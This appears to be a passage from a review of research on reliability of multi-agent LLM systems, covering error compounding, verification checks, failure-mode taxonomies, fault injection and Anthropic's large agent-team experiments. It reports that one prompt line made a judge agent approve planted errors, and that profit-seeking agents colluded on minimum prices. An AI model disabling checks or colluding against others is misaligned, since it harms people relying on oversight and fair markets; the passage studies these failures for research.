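A direct check against a trusted record is stronger. In another experiment by Basta and colleagues, models acted as customer-support agents that could change an account only if a system message confirmed the user's identity. Llama, which had given in to almost every user who was wrong about a factual question, never made an unauthorized change in 960 conversations. Neither did four of the other models, and all five carried out at least 98% of the authorized changes. The task was also simpler, though, because an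 explicit rule stated what to check. When a subagent reports something surprising, the nearest equivalent to the trusted record is the document or tool output behind the report, which the orchestrator can open.

When no record can settle the matter, a source's past accuracy may help. In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) gave models four other agents' answers to five earlier questions, without an answer key. In the harder setting, one agent was always right and the other three gave plausible wrong answers, so following the majority would fail.

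Small models trained with this history in their context mostly ignored it and judged the current answers by how convincing they looked. Zhou and colleagues therefore split the work into two stages. In the first, the model reads only the history and writes an assessment of each agent. In the second, it reads this assessment with the new question and answers, but not the original history. Hiding the new answers from the first stage prevents a persuasive answer from influencing the assessment of the agent that wrote it.

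On general-knowledge questions in the harder setting, Gemini 3 Flash's score rose from 84.4% to 97.8% when it also had to name the most reliable agent. On graduate-level science questions, Gemini 3 Pro's score rose from 90% to 100%, although that test had only 40 questions. The method can protect a lone correct agent from three wrong ones, which making the model more sceptical in general can't do.

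Relying on agents' track records also makes a trusted agent's mistakes more damaging. When the agent with the good record gave a wrong answer and an unreliable one gave the right answer, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy fell by more than 40%. A subagent that starts in a fresh context for a single task has no record of its own. If all the subagents run on the same model, the only record they have is that model's, which gives the orchestrator no reason to prefer one subagent's report to another's.

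## Measured reliability of whole systems on long tasks

When an orchestrator accepts the wrong report during a long task, later steps build on the error. Suppose five agents each carry out one step of a task, and each gets its step right with probability 0.9. If the result is right only when every step is right, the probability of success is 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

The psychologist Ivan Steiner called such tasks conjunctive in 1972, meaning that a group does only as well as its weakest member. Fortuna and Bertalanič apply the term to benchmarks such as SWE-bench, where agents fix bugs in real software, when the system works as a strict pipeline. In a vote, by contrast, the other agents' right answers can outweigh one agent's mistake.

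### A check between steps

A check after each step can stop an error before the next agent builds on it. Let p be the probability that a step is right and c the share of wrong outputs that the check catches. Suppose the check never rejects a right output, and the agent gets one new attempt after a rejection. A step then succeeds with probability

p + (1 − p) · c · p.

With p = 0.9 and c = 0.8, this is 97.2%, and the chance for all five steps rises to 87%.

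| Arrangement | Chance that all five steps are right |
|---|---|
| No check | 59% |
| One check at the end that catches 80% of wrong results, with one new attempt at the whole chain | 78% |
| A check after each step that catches 80% of errors | 87% |
| A check after each step that catches 29% of errors | 68% |

The last row uses the performance of the medical image verifiers, which accepted 71% of wrong answers. A single check at the end also wastes more work than checks between steps. It makes the system repeat all five steps in about a third of cases. This adds 1.6 steps on average, while checks between steps add 0.4.

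These figures assume that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. If a model makes the same mistake every time, the chain's success rate stays at 59%, and the check can only flag failures that would otherwise go unnoticed.

Many pipelines have no effective check. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a sequence of agents that estimated a probability. The later agents never verified that the earlier ones had found substantial evidence, but the pipeline still returned a confident estimate.

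### Teams and single agents on six benchmarks

The largest controlled comparison of whole systems is *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, which researchers at Google and MIT published in December 2025 and later revised. Kim and colleagues tested five designs:

- a single agent
- three independent agents, whose outputs the software joins together
- a centralized team, in which an orchestrator directs three subagents
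- a decentralized team, in which three agents debate
- a hybrid, with an orchestrator and some messages between subagents

They combined these designs with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks. One model was no longer available for two of the benchmarks, which left 260 configurations. Prompts and tools were the same for every design. The table gives the success rate of single agents and the relative change for two of the team designs, averaged over the models:

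| Benchmark | Single agent | Independent agents | Centralized team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (bugs in real software) | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| PlanCraft (making objects in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |
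| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |

Success on financial analysis rose from 34.9% to 63.1%, a relative increase of 80.8%. Debate did best on web research (+9.2%) and office tasks (+5.6%). Whether a team helps depends largely on the task, and the average change across all benchmarks and team designs was −0.3%.

The logs show that the two extremes differ because only one of the tasks had useful work for several agents. To make a diorite wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed six pieces of diorite and crafted the wall. A centralized team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft. Only the crafting job was necessary, because the agent doing it could look up the recipe in one step and see the inventory itself. In financial analysis, one agent could study the news, another a company's official filings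 and a third the effects on its operations. Each produced a useful report, and the orchestrator combined the three.

The results for independent agents provide little evidence about voting, because the software joined the agents' outputs without comparing them or taking a vote. The design therefore had no way to remove one agent's mistake.

Kim and colleagues also report that all systems had the same budget, an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial. Their other figures are hard to reconcile with this. A single agent could take at most 10 steps, three debating agents could take 27 between them, and the subagents in a centralized team could take 45. Single agents and centralized teams succeeded about equally often overall, but single agents achieved three times as many successes per 1,000 tokens. The teams therefore probably used about three times as many tokens, which would make their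 gains on financial analysis less impressive and their losses on planning worse.

### The 45% threshold

According to Kim and colleagues, adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. The idea is plausible, because a better single agent leaves fewer failures to correct while the cost of coordination remains. The number comes from a regression, a formula fitted to all 260 configurations. In simplified form, the effect of adding agents is

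0.040 − 0.236 · z,

where z is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations from the average. The effect reaches zero at z = 0.17, which the paper converts to 45%.

That crossing point is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the first coefficient runs from −0.074 to 0.155, and this range alone would put the crossing anywhere from z = −0.31 to z = 0.66. The conversion also seems slightly wrong, since single agents average about 46% and a point above the average should be higher than that.

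The evidence for the slope is also weaker than it first appears, because the 260 configurations come from only six benchmarks and results on the same benchmark resemble each other. When Kim and colleagues allowed for this, the p-value of the second coefficient rose from 0.004 to 0.105, above the usual limit of 0.05. They still call diminishing returns their most robust finding, because another coefficient kept a p-value of 0.004. But that coefficient shows only that all designs do better on benchmarks where single agents do well.

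Some individual benchmarks are also exceptions to the rule. Debate improved results on office tasks even though single agents already succeeded 62.9% of the time, and a centralized team worsened results on command-line tasks even though single agents succeeded only 34.4% of the time.

The full regression explains about 37% of the variation in success on configurations held out of the fitting (R² = 0.373). A simpler version that uses only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches an R² of 0.360, so the measurements of messages, overhead and error spread add almost nothing to the prediction. The full regression did better at ranking designs, choosing the best of the five in 87% of held-out cases from the same benchmarks.

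It did worse on newer models. Kim and colleagues tested three of them on web research:

| Model | Single agent | Independent agents | Best team design |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45% | 35% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 36% | 40% | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34% | 36% | 48% |

The formula wrongly predicted that the hybrid would win with each of the three models. The gains fit the idea of diminishing returns, since the model with the best single agent gained least from a team. But the last column shows the highest of four scores, so chance makes the teams look better. Three models on one benchmark are also too few to establish a threshold.

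Kim and colleagues also mixed strong and weak models within a centralized team. In each of the three model families, a weak orchestrator with strong subagents scored 2 to 5 points higher than a strong orchestrator with weak subagents. The differences are small for a test with 100 tasks, but they suggest that a good orchestrator can't make up for poor work by its subagents. Anthropic's Research feature, by contrast, used its stronger model as the orchestrator in 2025.

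### What "error amplification" measures

The same study reports that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, debating teams 7.8 times, hybrids 5.1 times and centralized teams 4.4 times. These figures can't be ratios of a team's failure rate to a single agent's. Even if a team fails whenever any member does, its failure rate is at most the single-agent rate multiplied by the number of agents, so a team of three can fail at most three times as often as one agent. In this study, no team could fail even twice as often, because single agents already failed on 53.4% of tasks.

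Kim and colleagues define two measures with similar names. The task-level measure is the simple ratio

A = (share of tasks the team fails) / (share of tasks a single agent fails).

The overall success rates give 0.630/0.534, or 1.18, for independent agents and 0.537/0.534, or 1.01, for centralized teams.

The figures of 17.2 and 4.4 come from the trace-level measure, which uses the tokens in the logs to estimate how much extra computation results from coordination failures between agents. This definition fits independent agents badly. They have by far the highest value, yet they exchange no messages, and the study's own classification of errors found no coordination failures among them. Elsewhere the paper interprets the same number differently, as individual mistakes that pass unchecked into the final output.

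The differences were much smaller on another of the paper's measures, the rate of factual errors. Independent agents made 4.6% more errors than a single agent. Teams that used an orchestrator or debate made 22.7% fewer on average, and up to 31.4% fewer on financial analysis, where the answers are numbers that are easy to compare. In the regression, trace-level amplification did not predict success once the other measurements were included (p = 0.658).

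The classification of errors gives better evidence of what an orchestrator does:

| Type of error | Single agent | Independent agents | Centralized team | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicting itself | 12.3–18.7% | 16.8% | 9.1% | 11.5% |
| Numbers that drift through rounding or conversion | 20.9–24.1% | 23.2% | 18.3% | 18.3% |
| Leaving out something already established | 15.8–25.2% | 24.1% | 8.3% | 11.2% |
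| Misunderstandings between agents | – | 0% | 1.8% | 3.2% |

An agent that reads the others' work removes many omissions and some contradictions, but adds a few misunderstandings. In the hybrid design, which has the most channels, misunderstandings rose to 12.4%. Centralized teams still succeeded no more often than single agents overall (46.3% and 46.6%), so either avoiding errors changed the outcome of too few tasks, or other losses cancelled the gain.

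### Failure modes in team logs

Success rates don't show what went wrong inside a team. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, collected more than 1,600 traces, or logs of complete runs, from seven frameworks for building teams of agents. The frameworks failed on 41% to 86.7% of their tasks. A close reading of 150 traces produced a list of 14 failure modes called MAST, and a language model then labelled the full collection. As shares of all the failures it labelled:

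| Category | Failure modes |
|---|---|
| Design of the system (44%) | Repeating steps (15.7%), not knowing when to stop (12.4%), disobeying the task (11.8%), losing the conversation history (2.8%), disobeying the assigned role (1.5%) |
| Misalignment between agents (32%) | Acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), not asking for clarification (6.8%), restarting the conversation (2.2%), ignoring another agent (1.9%), withholding information (0.85%) |
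| Verification (24%) | Wrong verification (9.1%), missing or incomplete verification (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

Cemri and colleagues also added a step that checked the result against the overall goal of the task, and success improved by 15.6%.

The models in this collection were mostly GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 2024 and early 2025. Newer models may make some of these errors much less often, and eliminating even one common error would change the shares. The study labelled only teams, so it can't show how often a single agent would have failed on the same tasks.

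A failure mode can also be common without causing failures. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the MAST labels to both failed and successful runs of agents that conduct investigations. With Gemini 3 Flash, repeated steps appeared in 71% of failed runs and 59% of successful ones, so most of this repetition was probably harmless. Wrong verification separated the runs much better:

| Model | Wrong verification in failed runs | In successful runs |
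|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 66% | 14% |
| Kimi K2 | 83% | 43% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 50% |

Part of this gap follows from the definition, since an agent can approve a wrong result only if one exists. But the gap is also consistent with the analysis of failed debates, where uncorrected mistakes mattered more than the number of mistakes.

Labellers rarely marked information as withheld (0.85%), whereas groups in the hidden-profile experiments often failed because their members kept decisive facts to themselves. Pitre and colleagues also found that poor information sharing was among the rarest of 26 labels in their failed debates. This is probably because logs contain only what agents wrote, so a labeller can't detect that an agent left out a fact without knowing what each agent had read. In many of these tasks, all the agents also started with the same information.

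Pitre and colleagues also measured how many traces it takes to find each kind of failure. Fifty traces were enough to find all the broad categories, but about 8% of the detailed labels had still not appeared after 200. A list built from 150 traces therefore probably covers every broad category but may lack some rare failures.

Labels from language models can also depend on which model assigns them. Teams often finish a wrong run without any error message, so someone has to work out afterwards why it failed. *MAESTRO* (2026) gave several models the same final responses and correct answers, and the models disagreed about the causes.

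Giving agents separate contexts would prevent some of the MAST failures. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents with private information and no common workspace. It argues that lost conversation history, restarted conversations and repeated steps, which together make up about a fifth of the failures in MAST, can happen only in a shared process. The claim about repeated steps is too strong, because isolated agents can still duplicate each other's work, as two of Anthropic's early subagents did when they researched the same supply chains. Separate contexts also bring new failures, such as never discovering that another agent has a needed ability. Other failures, such as delegating work and not using the result, occur with or without a common workspace.

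### Planting faults on purpose

Logs show which errors accompany failure, but not which ones cause it. To test for causes, an experimenter can deliberately introduce an error and observe how the system responds, a method called fault injection. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) explains that many faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to wait for in a working system.

Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *MAS-FIRE*, planted 15 kinds of fault in three systems, each running on GPT-5 and on DeepSeek-V3. They changed prompts, rewrote agents' outputs on the way to the next agent, or sent messages to the wrong place. Their robustness score is

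(tasks solved despite the fault) / (tasks solved without it).

MetaGPT writes programs in a fixed sequence of roles, such as planning and coding, whereas Table-Critic, which answers questions about tables, uses a judge to send faulty answers back for revision.

| Planted fault | MetaGPT | Table-Critic |
|---|---|---|
| A plan that nobody can carry out | 44% (DeepSeek-V3), 56% (GPT-5) | Over 89% with both models |
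| Two conflicting roles for one agent | 24% to 32% | 91% (DeepSeek-V3), 79% (GPT-5) |
| An order to trust another agent without checking | As low as 0% | 71% (DeepSeek-V3), 6% (GPT-5) |
| A contradictory or vague request | At most 14% | 17% to 41% |

The loop with a judge did much better than the sequence, as we would expect given how errors compound along a chain. But the two systems worked on different tasks, and a broken plan may do more damage in programming than in reading a table. A fairer test would run both structures on the same tasks.

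Jia and colleagues told Table-Critic's judge to accept everything the answering agent wrote, then planted errors in that agent's reasoning. With GPT-5 as the judge, the system followed the instruction and approved the errors. DeepSeek-V3 often ignored the instruction and checked the reasoning anyway. A model that ignores a bad instruction may also ignore a good one, so this result doesn't make DeepSeek-V3 the safer judge. It does show that one sentence in a prompt can switch off a check while the system appears to run normally.

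Some of the low scores were unavoidable. In one example of a vague request, "sort by revenue descending" became "organize the data appropriately". If the data must still be sorted by revenue to pass the benchmark, checks between agents can't recover that requirement, and someone would have to ask the user.

The robustness score also lacks a baseline. Each system attempted each task once, and a second attempt without a fault would fail on some of the tasks that the first one solved. This matters most for Camel, the third system, in which two agents cooperate on simulated shopping. Camel solved only 33% to 38% of tasks without faults, so part of its loss under every fault may be due to chance.

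Some faults did almost no harm to MetaGPT. It still scored above 93% when Jia and colleagues sent it duplicate or misdirected messages, or sent messages back to their sender. Ordinary code in the system removes duplicates, detects loops and delivers messages only to agents with a matching role, so handling these faults doesn't depend on a model detecting them. MetaGPT's score also fell less than Camel's when Jia and colleagues deleted important details from a message. MetaGPT scored over 90%, while Camel scored about 67%. MetaGPT's agents could look up the missing details in a shared store of messages, which they couldn't have done if they had been completely isolated.

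An earlier study, *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, made whole agents faulty and compared three structures on four tasks. Performance fell by 5.5% when one agent directed two others that also talked to each other, and by 10.5% and 23.7% in the other two structures. The study then let agents challenge each other's outputs and added an inspector to review and correct messages, which recovered up to 96.4% of the errors.

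### Searching for vulnerabilities together and apart

Anthropic tested much larger teams in its August 2026 study, which also included the scout and hidden-profile experiments. In one part, 45 agents searched 15 open-source projects for security vulnerabilities. Each agent had its own virtual machine and the same prompt, and all could write on a shared forum. They reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided which were valid and new. For comparison, isolated agents each searched a part of the code assigned by the experimenters.

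| Claude Mythos Preview | Communicating agents | Isolated agents |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities found | 266 | 21 |
| Tokens | 27 million | 6.5 million |
| Found per million tokens | 9.9 | 3.2 |
| Where they searched | Anywhere in the projects | Assigned parts of the core code |

The ratio of 266 to 21 greatly overstates the benefit of communication. The communicating agents used four times as many tokens, and they found about half of their vulnerabilities outside the core code, where the isolated agents had no instructions to look. In the core code alone, the communicating agents found about 4.9 vulnerabilities per million tokens, which Anthropic considers comparable to the isolated agents' rate. Freedom to search elsewhere may therefore explain most of the difference that remains after accounting for token use, and isolated agents could have had that freedom too.

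Only 12 vulnerabilities appeared in both lists, and Anthropic calls the two methods complementary. Those 12 are a small share of the 133 that the communicating agents found, but more than half of the 21 that the isolated agents found. If the two searches were independent, this overlap would imply about 230 vulnerabilities in the core code (133 × 21 / 12), including those both methods missed. The true number is probably higher, because both methods tend to find the easy ones.

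Communication led the agents to build tools and specialize in particular kinds of vulnerability. The model's ability still mattered a great deal, since a communicating team of Claude Opus 4.8 agents found only 41.

### Eighty agents building a game

An agent that misses a vulnerability doesn't hinder another agent's search, but the parts of a large program depend on each other. Anthropic therefore asked teams of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game in 12 hours. The agents shared a forum and a code repository. To add work to the common version, an agent had to open a pull request (a proposal to merge a set of changes).

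Five models coordinated in very different ways. With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 opened 876 and 980 pull requests respectively but completed few of them, because the changes often conflicted and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but their agents avoided conflicts by rarely touching each other's files. Only Sonnet 5 merged most of its work while its agents also edited the same files.

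Even with better coordination, all the games were bad, with baffling interfaces and a pace that didn't suit human players. Assigning roles or appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference. Anthropic attributes the failure to poor taste and a need for human direction. If so, a team can merge all its code without conflict and still fail, and changing how its agents communicate would not fix the problem.

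### Copies that make the same choice

Copies of one model tend to make the same decision in the same situation, even when they have a huge number of options. Anthropic collected several examples:

- In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents started a branch of the code with exactly the same name, "mvp-game-loop".
- In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".
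- When each agent in a team had to create something impressive, more than half built either a ray tracer, which is a program that renders images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself. They then ran into similar failures.

Correlated errors weaken a vote for the same reason, but on a shared system, identical choices can cause harm even when each is sensible alone. In another experiment, agents that could not communicate with each other had to get their jobs through a queue with limited capacity. Each started a program that requested a place up to 30 times a second. In one run, the agents made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

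A channel might have let the agents in the queue take turns, and Anthropic suggests a central forum for agreeing on such rules. But a channel doesn't ensure variety. The agents that built ray tracers and compilers could talk to each other, and their projects still lacked it. A channel can also help agents coordinate against everyone else. In a simulated market, three to eight agents sold goods, each instructed to maximize its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. They still matched each other's prices to the penny without any direct channel, because they could read them on a public list. A designer who wanted to isolate these agents would have had to hide the list too.

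Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more than those in the experiment, because they will have different histories and run on different models. Subagents that start at the same moment with nearly the same assignment are more like the agents in the experiment.

### What the studies hold constant

These studies answer different questions, because they compare different things:

| Study | What it compares | Computation | Newest models in the main tests |
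|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | One agent with four kinds of team | Equal budgets reported, probably unequal use | GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Cemri and colleagues | Kinds of failure in seven frameworks | Not matched | Mostly GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Jia and colleagues | The same system with and without a fault | Same settings | GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 |
| Anthropic, vulnerabilities | Communicating and isolated agents | 27 million and 6.5 million tokens | Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 |
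| Anthropic, games | Five models and several team sizes | 12 hours for each team | Claude Sonnet 5 |

Even a comparison with a single agent can mislead if the team has more room to reason. Fortuna and Bertalanič let agents revise their answers to school mathematics problems after reading their teammates' answers. With five agents, accuracy rose from 34.1% to 61.9%. The number of peers made almost no difference, as the gain was 26.5 points when each agent read one peer's answer and 26.6 points when it read 29. The first prompt had asked for an answer before any reasoning, so much of the gain probably came from the chance to reason. A single agent with five times the tokens gained 12.4 points. Varying the number of peers is an easy way to test whether an improvement comes from the team, and a similar test could separate the effect of communication from that of freedom of search in Anthropic's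 vulnerability experiment.

Kim and colleagues' study is the best-controlled comparison, but it has the shortest tasks. Its single agents took about 7 turns per trial, while Anthropic's 45 communicating agents used an average of 600,000 tokens each. In 7 turns, an agent has little opportunity to build on an early error or fill its context, which are two of the main reasons to split the work. The long experiments leave room for both problems but do not compare the team with a single agent that has the same tokens and freedom.

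All the models in the table are older than the strongest models of December 2026. In the game experiment, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 handled the same repository in nearly opposite ways, which suggests that results about coordination go out of date quickly.
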